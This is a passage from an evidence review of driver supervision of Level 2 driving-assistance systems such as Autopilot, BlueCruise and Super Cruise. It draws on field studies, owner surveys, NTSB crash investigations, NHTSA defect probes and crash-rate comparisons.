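The study provides very little evidence about rare failures because its cars needed help so often. By the figures above, a tricky situation arose about every 13 miles on Autopilot, so a regular commuter might meet several a week. Fridman's team suggested that these frequent difficulties kept drivers from trusting the car too much, and that drivers might therefore supervise a better system less well. Their result is compatible with the theory that critics of Level 2 rely on, because the drivers were supervising an unreliable car, which people should do fairly well according to that theory.

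Fridman and colleagues conceded several other limits, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer reports in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. Their drivers were technically minded early users, and none were teenagers. Problems might also appear over longer periods. The labelling of tricky situations and the link between functional vigilance and actual safety were open to question too.

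Niedermeyer, a declared critic who disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, also objects to how drivers were recruited. MIT screened the people who borrowed its cars for criminal records and bad driving, and gave them more training than a buyer would get. It found Tesla owners through flyers, forums and word of mouth, and enthusiasts may have wanted to make Autopilot look good. The participant on Slashdot, who had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre, reported remembering the cameras perhaps 1% of the time.

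Selection and filming probably made the drivers Fridman's team studied look more attentive than drivers usually are. But IIHS's volunteers also had training and cameras in the car, and many still became distracted. The two bodies of research differ mainly in what they measured. IIHS looked at what drivers did while the car was driving without trouble, and Fridman's team looked at what they did just before they had to intervene, so both findings could be true of the same person.

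Other recordings do contain lapses. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020), a study of 50 drivers in their own cars, collected 235 safety-critical events over 12 months, 47 of which involved partial automation. In 57% of those 47, the driver was misusing the system, for instance by using it off the motorway, doing something else or driving hands-free. In 13%, the system neither reacted nor gave a warning. These figures do not show that misuse caused the events, which would require knowing how often the same drivers misused the system on trips when nothing happened.

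### What happens when drivers step in

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), published in November 2026, covers takeovers from a wider range of drivers and cars. Its dataset contains 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The MIT programme, by Wang and Zhou's count, had 122 participants. The recordings come from openpilot, a driver assistance kit that can steer a car itself or log what the factory system does. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips. People who install such a kit and share their drives are not typical motorists, so this dataset is also skewed towards enthusiasts.

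Wang and Zhou analysed driver behaviour in 6,206 takeovers in which the car was only following its lane or the vehicle ahead. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Studies that measure the driver's response from the moment of disengagement will therefore make many drivers look slower than they were.

Stepping in did not end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They compared the *time to collision* (how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds) in the five seconds before and after. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision came after the switch-off. When drivers braked, it came an average of about 1.2 seconds later. This means that a supervisor has to act some time before the last possible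 moment. It does not prove that the drivers had waited too long, because brakes take time to work.

The dataset also offers some evidence that drivers notice when the car misjudges a gap. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers braked after taking over, relating braking to *looming*, which is how fast the gap is closing relative to the distance left. They applied the model to the seconds before takeovers and to similar stretches in which the driver left the system on. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster than a human driver would have allowed, according to the model.

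Drivers were therefore responding to how the car behaved, as a supervisor should. The same method might help find late interventions by identifying approaches that most drivers would have interrupted but a particular driver did not. It could not show whether a driver who did nothing had missed the danger or had correctly judged that the car would brake.

### Basic and door-to-door features compared

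None of these studies compares drivers using basic Level 2 features with drivers using door-to-door ones, so they do not directly test the critics' argument that one label covers two different jobs. The Volvo trials covered motorway-type roads, which carry about a third of American traffic, and Pilot Assist did not handle junctions. The Tesla reminder study included some driving with automated lane changes and route-following, but did not analyse it separately.

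Wang and Zhou's data include city streets but do not fill the gap either. The study excluded takeovers that led into a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a red light or stop sign, to avoid mixing planned manoeuvres with corrections. This makes sense for a basic feature, because the driver always has to handle red lights. With a door-to-door feature, however, a takeover at a red light may be the most important kind of correction.

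MIT researchers have studied how drivers recover when Super Cruise, a hands-free system, disengages by itself, and Reagan and colleagues cite that work as a reason for concern about response times. But such work provides little evidence about silent failures. Reagan and colleagues also say that features that change lanes or handle junctions may raise different safety concerns from the system they tested.

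It is hard to predict how drivers using door-to-door features would compare with those in Fridman's study. Door-to-door users encounter more pedestrians, junctions and unusual situations per mile, and they may stay as alert as Fridman's drivers if the features make frequent mistakes. But Fridman's drivers coped mainly by anticipating trouble, and someone using a door-to-door feature has less reason to switch it off before a difficult junction, because it is meant to handle junctions.

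A useful study would have the same people drive the same streets with each kind of feature for several months. It would also have to record the car's errors independently of the driver's interventions, or it would miss the errors that nobody corrected.

### What hands and eyes leave out

Most of this research measures supervision by where drivers look, what they hold and whether they touch the wheel. These measures can show that a driver is not supervising, because a driver looking at a phone cannot see a lorry, but they are much weaker evidence that a driver is supervising well. In the Swedish test-track experiments, some drivers watched an obstacle approach and still hit it because they expected the car to respond.

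The field studies show the same gap. Of the nine Tesla lockouts in which the video showed the driver's hands, eight began with a hand already on the wheel. The driver in England who missed Autopilot's warning appeared to be watching the road. The Volvo study did not track gaze, so a driver who held a phone while looking ahead would count as distracted, and one who stared ahead while thinking about something else would count as attentive.

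Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, but a driver's expectations sometimes show in behaviour. A driver who does not trust the car to stop may move a foot to the brake while the lorry ahead is still far away, whereas one who trusts it may leave the foot on the floor. The Volvo and Tesla researchers coded hands and side tasks in detail but did not report foot movements, which might have distinguished these two drivers even when both were looking at the lorry.

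## What drivers and experts understand by the levels

Cameras can show where a driver is looking but not what the driver expects the car to do, so researchers also survey and interview drivers. The answers give a fair idea of whether people know what supervising a car requires. They reveal less about whether people understand the SAE levels, because in most studies researchers ask owners about the features of their own cars and never mention the levels.

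### What owners know about their cars

McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018), in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 1,212 owners of cars from the 2016 and 2017 model years. They asked about individual features, such as adaptive cruise control and blind spot monitoring, rather than Level 2 combinations. The American motoring organization AAA summarized the results in *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018). About 80% of owners with blind spot monitoring did not know its limits or wrongly believed it could do things such as reliably detect cyclists. About a quarter of those with forward collision warning or lane departure warning felt comfortable doing other things while driving, even though these features only give warnings.

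Owners still had large gaps in their knowledge seven years later. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025. The survey included 28 true-or-false statements about adaptive cruise control and lane centring, for example that sun glare may affect lane centring (true). Recent car buyers got about two-thirds right. Someone who knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score the same. Yet 44% of people who had bought a new car with adaptive cruise control gave their understanding of it the highest rating.

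Among people whose cars had adaptive cruise control, only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers recalled the seller telling them when it might not work as expected. Some had bought their cars up to five years earlier and may have forgotten, so the true figures may be higher. Mason and colleagues recruited participants through a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its users may not be typical drivers.

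It is unclear how much of this knowledge a supervisor needs. In a simulator study that Mason and colleagues cite, drivers who understood adaptive cruise control better reacted faster in several situations it could not handle. But nobody can remember every limitation. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) suggest that training should focus on the driver's role and the fact that these systems are fallible. On that view, getting the question about sun glare wrong matters little as long as the driver knows they have to watch the road.

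### Who is steering, and with whose hands

A supervising driver also needs to know what the car will do when they step in. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane. Tesla's switched off, and General Motors' came back on by itself only if the car was centred again and could detect the lane lines.

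The researchers showed owners a video of a driver moving to one side of the lane and back, and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners of all four makes thought it would stay on. This is a risky mistake for Tesla and General Motors owners, because a driver who edges away from a lorry and then relaxes their grip may believe the car is steering when nobody is.

Owners were also confused about whether they had to hold the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. General Motors and Ford allowed hands-free driving on certain roads and advertised it heavily, yet 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for long hands-free stretches. Because owners made mistakes in both directions,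 the results suggest general uncertainty about what each system allows, rather than simply a belief that the cars drive themselves.

The sample was probably better informed than most owners. To take part, people had to use the system at least sometimes and find information about it on a picture of the car's display, a test that 1,491 people failed.

Mueller and colleagues then showed a video of a pickup truck whose trailer was swerving in the next lane. Between 73% and 80% of each group said they would have both hands on the wheel. After allowing for how often people normally drove hands-free, owners of Ford and Nissan cars were about half as likely as the others to say they would have no hands on the wheel. So a system that lets people steer along with it may keep them more involved, even if they cannot describe how it works. But Nissan buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers, and the survey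 recorded only what people said they would do.

### Feeling safe enough not to watch

In an earlier IIHS survey, 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems answered questions about their habits in 2021. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) report the results in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*.

| Share of users who... | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
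|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on (off) | 60% (2%) | 14% (2%) | 32% (3%) |
| Thought looking away for more than a few seconds was safe with the system on (off) | 76% (9%) | 27% (5%) | 36% (4%) |
| Had needed to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 23% | 48% |

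Many of these people did not accept Level 2's basic condition that the driver watches the road. Their answers fit the recordings of drivers who became more distracted as they got used to a system. But someone can feel comfortable breaking a rule they know, so the 53% and 42% are not estimates of how many drivers misunderstood their role. Most of those who felt comfortable had a particular setting in mind. Among the Super Cruise users, 95% named motorways with free-flowing traffic, and only 10% named stop-and-go traffic.

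The level was the same for all three groups, so it alone cannot explain the differences between them. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which may suggest to people that they can relax in other ways too, even though a camera checks where they are looking. Super Cruise users were also older and mostly answered by phone, while Autopilot users were younger and mostly answered online. Mueller and colleagues could not separate the effect of the systems' design from the effect of these differences between users.

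Some drivers also misunderstand the measures meant to keep them attentive. Super Cruise and Autopilot lock out drivers who ignore reminders to pay attention, and about four in ten users of each said they had been locked out. But when asked why, 20 people described something else, such as bad weather or the system switching off because they had steered. Drivers can only learn to pay attention from a lockout if they realize that inattention caused it.

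### Two kinds of supervision in the same car

The best comparison of basic and door-to-door features comes from Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. All of the drivers had Autopilot, and 82% also had the test version of Full Self-Driving, which drove on city streets but was Level 2, like Autopilot.

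The drivers described supervising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as very different jobs. With Autopilot, 73 said driving took less effort, and 46 described becoming complacent or looking away from the road. One reported going 44 miles without looking up. With Full Self-Driving, 25 said driving took more effort. They compared supervising it to babysitting or sitting beside a learner, and one had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Drivers also described gripping the wheel tightly with Full Self-Driving and keeping their hands and feet more relaxed with Autopilot.

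This supports the critics' complaint that one label covers different kinds of work. Because the door-to-door feature made so many mistakes, it was harder work to supervise, and its drivers seem to have watched it more closely. Drivers relaxed with the system that rarely surprised them, as the automation conundrum predicts. The same reasoning suggests that they would relax with a later version of Full Self-Driving that made far fewer mistakes, but interviews from 2022 cannot show whether they did.

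Tesla had warned users of the test version by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". One driver used almost the same words in the interview, and so may have remembered the warning. But the email also told drivers to stay alert when using Autopilot, and many did not. The frequent errors probably did more than the email's wording to keep people watching.

Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish drivers who misunderstood a rule from those who knowingly broke it. One person had used Autopilot on ordinary streets without realizing that it was meant for highways. Others hung weights on the steering wheel to get around the car's check that they were holding it. Another driver, who took their eyes off the road for minutes at a time, said, "I know you shouldn't do that". A clearer description of Level 2 might have helped the first driver, but the others already knew they were breaking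 the rules.

These drivers were not typical motorists, since the researchers found them through Tesla forums and social media, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers. The counts include only people who raised a subject in answer to broad questions, so more than 46 may have been complacent.

### Testing the SAE wording

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether people understand the six levels. In July 2018 they gave 111 people SAE's names and definitions, and 181 people six alternative types described in plainer language. For each level or type, participants chose which of four jobs they would do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored one point for each job they correctly chose or left out, so guessing would earn about two points out of four.

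The average score across the types was 2.77. People did best at the two ends of the scale, where either the person or the car does everything. The plainer wording did significantly better than SAE's for Level 1 but worse for Level 4. The two wordings did not differ significantly for Level 2, which the alternative scheme called "supervised driving".

This result weakens the case for solving the problem by renaming Level 2, because people scored only about 2.6 even with "supervised" in the name. However, the alternative definition may have been partly to blame. In it, the technology performs all of the driving tasks, including monitoring the road, "but that requires human supervision". A reader could reasonably conclude that the car does the monitoring and leave that box empty. SAE's version had the driver complete "the object and event detection and response subtask", which is more accurate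 but hard for a layperson to follow. Neither definition used everyday words to explain that drivers must keep watching the road because the car will miss things.

The comparison for Level 2 involved only about 155 people, too few to detect a small improvement. Their average age was about 62, and unlike drivers on the road, they had the definition in front of them. Seppelt and colleagues also suggested that the public might need only two categories, driving and riding, but they did not test this.

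### Experts are not sure either

Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop in 2023 with seven European experts from universities, research institutes, public bodies and the car industry. The experts split into groups representing drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, and discussed how each would use the levels. The study's account of what drivers need therefore comes from experts imagining themselves as drivers. It can help identify possible problems but cannot show how common they are.

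The experts thought that salespeople might use the levels to make a car attractive. Kim and colleagues object that people still read the levels as a ranking. They recommend describing what a system can do separately from what the human has to do, instead of combining both in one number.

Specialists also misuse the terminology. In *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, an article for the news site Streetsblog, Koopman criticized a survey by the research company J.D. Power, an MIT consortium and an industry education group. The survey asked people what "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" meant and marked their answers against SAE's definitions. But in J3016, SAE rejects the term "self-driving" and says that calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated" is incorrect, so one of the answers marked right was wrong by SAE's own standard. Koopman concluded that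 if such a team could not use the levels correctly, the average consumer had little hope of doing so.

### Can a document mislead people who never read it?

Hardly any drivers read J3016, and they are unlikely to come across the SAE levels in their owner's manuals. Kim and colleagues checked manuals for Level 2 systems including Autopilot, Super Cruise, BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist, and found that the manufacturers used their own brand names and left the levels out. Any effect J3016 has on drivers must therefore be indirect, which is a strong objection to blaming it for what owners get wrong about their cars.

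Drivers may get some of their ideas about the levels from news reports. Kim and colleagues give examples of articles that use the levels to explain new cars, and Koopman says that journalists and regulators he deals with often misunderstand them. This shows that the levels reach the public, but not that readers misunderstand their own role in driving. An experiment could test whether they do by describing the same car to two groups, mentioning its SAE level to only one, and asking both who has to watch the road.

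There is better evidence that product names influence people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues in which names with "auto" or "automatic" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely than names with "assist". The same study found that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on sale there. But carmakers, not SAE, chose names like "Autopilot". Some advertising does use the levels. For example, the suppliers ZF and Mobileye promote "L2+" systems. It is conjecture that this advertising changes what drivers believe.

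The legal route is the best documented, because anyone can read the statutes. But the Level 2 loophole in many American state laws affects which rules manufacturers must follow, not what drivers believe. Drivers might be worse off because the law did not require a safeguard, but none of these surveys tested that.

The levels may also influence what carmakers try to build. Experts at the workshop said that development teams use them to agree on rough goals for a new car, then switch to describing specific features. Policymakers do much the same when they move from general discussion to detailed rules. A team that starts with the goal of "Level 2" could take the driver's attention for granted, since the definition makes the driver responsible for supervising. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it is an afternoon's discussion among seven experts. The three systems in the habits survey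 also show that carmakers aiming for the same level can make very different choices about how to keep a driver involved.

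## Crash investigations and crash rates

Recordings and surveys mostly cover trips that ended safely. Crash investigators study the rare trips on which a Level 2 feature made a mistake and the driver did not correct it. The most detailed American investigations come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot order recalls, which are NHTSA's responsibility.

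A crash investigation can show how supervision failed in one car, but not how often drivers supervise successfully. Crash rates also reflect successful supervision, but its effect on them is hard to isolate.

### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise, Ford's basic Level 2 feature, running in hands-free mode. The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and was following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped ahead in the middle lane. Its driver was very drunk, but nobody could establish why the car had stopped. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from the Mach-E's data.

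Twenty-nine seconds before impact, the car displayed a warning and sounded a chime because the driver had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds. About 12 seconds before impact, the Honda came into clear view, 1,300 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. At least some of its rear lights were probably on.

A second alert came eight seconds before impact. Like the first, it came only after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds, so the driver's eyes must have been off the road when the Honda came into view. Around this time, the driver of a Chevrolet further ahead changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, and the Ford driver may have missed this clue.

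In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for a total of four seconds, in three glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds each. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds or less. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither he nor the car braked or swerved before the Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

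The first of those three glances at the road came 3.6 seconds before impact, when the Honda was almost 400 feet away. On a dry road, a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.5 seconds could have stopped in about 360 feet. But this driver would have had to recognize in 0.4 seconds that the car ahead was stationary. In a laboratory study that NTSB cites, people shown brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

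Throughout those five seconds, the driver monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The car was also unlikely to brake by itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect that generation of the system to respond to a stationary car at night at that speed.

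The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but did not mention the 65 mph limit. Ford had chosen this limit, which created a systematic gap, and could have described it in a sentence. J3016 allows such gaps at Level 2 and does not require the maker to disclose them.

Someone driving an ordinary car could also have hit the Honda while reading a map. The Chevrolet's driver, who was controlling the speed manually, narrowly missed it. The NTSB attributes the Ford driver's inattention to overreliance on BlueCruise, citing the earlier alerts and his familiarity with the system. That inference is reasonable, but investigators never interviewed him, and nobody knows how often he looked at the screen when driving without BlueCruise.

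### Four more fatal crashes

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone at 3:16 a.m. NTSB estimates that the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. At 72 mph, the nearer stopped car could have been in view for about five seconds, but another car that swerved around it may have blocked the view for part of that time.

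The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for all of the last five seconds. But a still image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tried this in another Mach-E, the system consistently recorded looking at the phone as looking at the road. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. A drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit might have crashed in any car, so this case is better evidence about the camera than about how well sober people supervise.

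The first fatal Level 2 crash that NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact. Tesla had not designed the car to detect crossing traffic.

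Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the steering sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, and the car displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. The 25 seconds may be an underestimate, because such sensors often miss a resting hand. The driver's lack of any reaction is better evidence that he was not watching. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, but some of the devices were too damaged to examine fully.

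In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that the car was travelling at 69 mph and that neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* reports that the driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and that the car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds before impact.

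Fatigue from supervising for a long time cannot explain a lapse within ten seconds of switching the system on. The driver may have learned to trust Autopilot on earlier trips, or may have switched it on so they could do something else, as some drivers in the Volvo field trials may have done.

Walter Huang's crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 was different because Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier where an exit splits from the highway. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, this movement began seven seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six.

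Days before the crash, Autopilot had steered Huang's car towards the same spot and he had corrected it in time, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. On the day of the crash, a strategy game was active on his phone during the commute.

Like the drivers in the MIT recordings, Huang apparently anticipated trouble at a known weak spot, but not on the day of the crash. Even when an error is predictable, the driver has to catch it every time it occurs.

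### Dividing the cause between driver and design

NTSB states a *probable cause* for each crash and usually adds contributing factors.

| Crash | What people did | What the design did or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver was inattentive through overreliance | Allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Driver was distracted, probably by a phone game, and overreliant | Steered out of the lane; monitored the driver ineffectively |
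| Delray Beach, 2019 | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver was inattentive through overreliance | Allowed disengagement and use on unsuitable roads |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver was distracted, probably by navigation, and overreliant; the Honda's driver may have stopped because of drink | Could not detect and respond to the stopped car |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver was drunk, speeding, probably distracted by a phone, and overreliant | Allowed excessive speed, including in a work zone |

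All five findings mention both overreliance and the car's design. In four of them the design is only a contributing factor, but in the NTSB's finding on Mountain View, Autopilot's steering is part of the probable cause. This may be because the car steered into danger there, whereas in the other crashes it failed to respond to something in its way.

In its Delray Beach investigation, NTSB also faulted Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to a copy of the findings in the AI Incident Database, the road was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, and NHTSA had no method of checking that automakers had suitable safeguards. Ford restricted hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways and used a camera to track the driver's gaze, both of which NTSB had been recommending to other automakers. Ford's cars still crashed, so having a safeguard does not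 guarantee that it works well.

NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts have to divide responsibility themselves, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

The case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator as the car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

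The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that McGee alone was to blame because pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot.

The verdict is evidence against the fear that a supervising driver will take all the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. McGee admitted he was inattentive, but the jury still held the designer partly responsible for his inattention. However, the percentages are one jury's judgment about responsibility, not a measure of how much Autopilot increased the chance of a crash.

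A driver's own account of a crash can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Without the car's data, the crash could easily have been counted as a failure of the automation.

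### When a pattern becomes a defect

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". Eight months later NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the same crash. The two findings are consistent. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect a crossing lorry, so it worked as designed when it failed to brake, but the design also allowed the driver to stop watching.

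NHTSA opened another, broader investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) the following year. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data.

Of the 467 crashes that remained, 211 were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that let them do so little, and described the result as a "critical safety gap".

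Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023, before the case closed, it recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because some updated cars had crashed.

These numbers show that supervision failed in more crashes than the few NTSB investigated. They cannot show how often it failed, because NHTSA selected the 211 collisions partly on the basis that an attentive driver could have responded. The count would be 211 whether drivers had prevented ten similar collisions or 10,000.

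In 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's door-to-door feature, after crashes in which the system had not alerted drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. By July 2026, Condon reports, the agency had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. J3016 does not require a Level 2 feature to give such alerts, but NHTSA can still treat their absence as a possible defect.

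A separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. The investigation supports the critics' point that a door-to-door feature gives drivers new things to supervise, but the count doesn't show how often such incidents happen per mile.

In September 2026 NHTSA also opened an investigation into openpilot, the kit used in the takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11. The takeover recordings show drivers stepping in, and the crashes presumably include cases where they did not. Dividing one count by the other would not give the probability that a driver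 fails to step in when needed, because the two sets cover different drivers and trips.

Stopped vehicles appear repeatedly in these investigations. Engineers know that systems combining radar and cameras handle them poorly, and an attentive driver can usually see them. But drivers rarely meet a stopped vehicle in their lane on a flowing motorway, so this weakness can still surprise the person supervising.

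### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 feature was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved. By December 2025, according to the NTSB, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other makers fewer than ten each.

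Much of this difference comes from how makers find out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports began with that data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

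Tesla's share falls from about 85% to about 56% in a rough calculation that leaves out every crash makers learned of through automatic data. Even this comparison is imperfect, because makers would have learned of some of those crashes in other ways.

The reports also lack the miles driven with each system on, so a maker may have many reports because its system is dangerous, because its customers use it a lot, or because its cars are good at reporting crashes. Counting the cars on the road would not solve this. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had lane centring, but owners can leave it off.

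In 2017 NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report miles driven with automation on. NHTSA never did, and in 2026 NTSB closed the recommendation, classifying NHTSA's action as unacceptable. NTSB now recommends automatic crash notification and better data recording, which would improve crash counts but still not provide the miles driven with automation on.

### Miles without a fair comparison

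Carmakers know how far their customers drive with these systems, and can make the systems look safe by comparing their crashes per mile with a national average. The comparison can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

Suppose people crash once every million miles on motorways and once every 400,000 miles elsewhere, and drive a third of their miles on motorways. Their overall rate is then one crash every 500,000 miles. Now suppose they use a Level 2 feature only on motorways, and it has no effect on safety. The maker could truthfully report one crash per million miles with the feature on, and the feature would look twice as safe as average driving.

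The definition of a crash can widen the gap. Tesla's safety reports have counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, and for years compared them with national figures based on police reports, which include milder collisions. If an airbag deployed in one in three police-reported crashes, the useless feature in this example would appear six times as safe as average.

Other differences also make the automated miles look safer. Cars with Level 2 features are newer than average and usually have automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes whether or not the car is steering itself. Their owners may be older or better off than the average driver. People also tend to switch the feature off before roadworks or in heavy rain, so some of the most difficult miles are counted as manual. Comparing the same cars with the feature on and off removes the difference in cars but not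 the difference in driving conditions.

BlueCruise shows how easy it is to produce a favorable crash rate. In December 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that customers had driven that distance in five years. Ford presented the total as a sign of the system's popularity. But Ford had reported only three fatal Level 2 crashes to NHTSA by the end of 2025, so anyone could combine the two figures to get 0.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Norman's figure for all American driving was about one death per 100 million miles.

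BlueCruise is not necessarily three times as safe. The first number is based on fatal crashes and the second on deaths, and the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia alone killed three people. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on limited-access highways, which have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The mileage includes most of 2026, but the crash count does not. Ford also learned of two of the three crashes more or less by chance, and may have missed others.

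Three crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the data were complete, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The top of that range would be worrying for such safe roads, and the bottom would be excellent.

### What the fairer comparisons found

Insurance and police records allow a better comparison, between similar cars with and without partial automation. In 2024 IIHS studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It compared crash rates for cars with Level 2 features and for the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. According to NTSB's summary, IIHS accounted for factors such as headlight quality and found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

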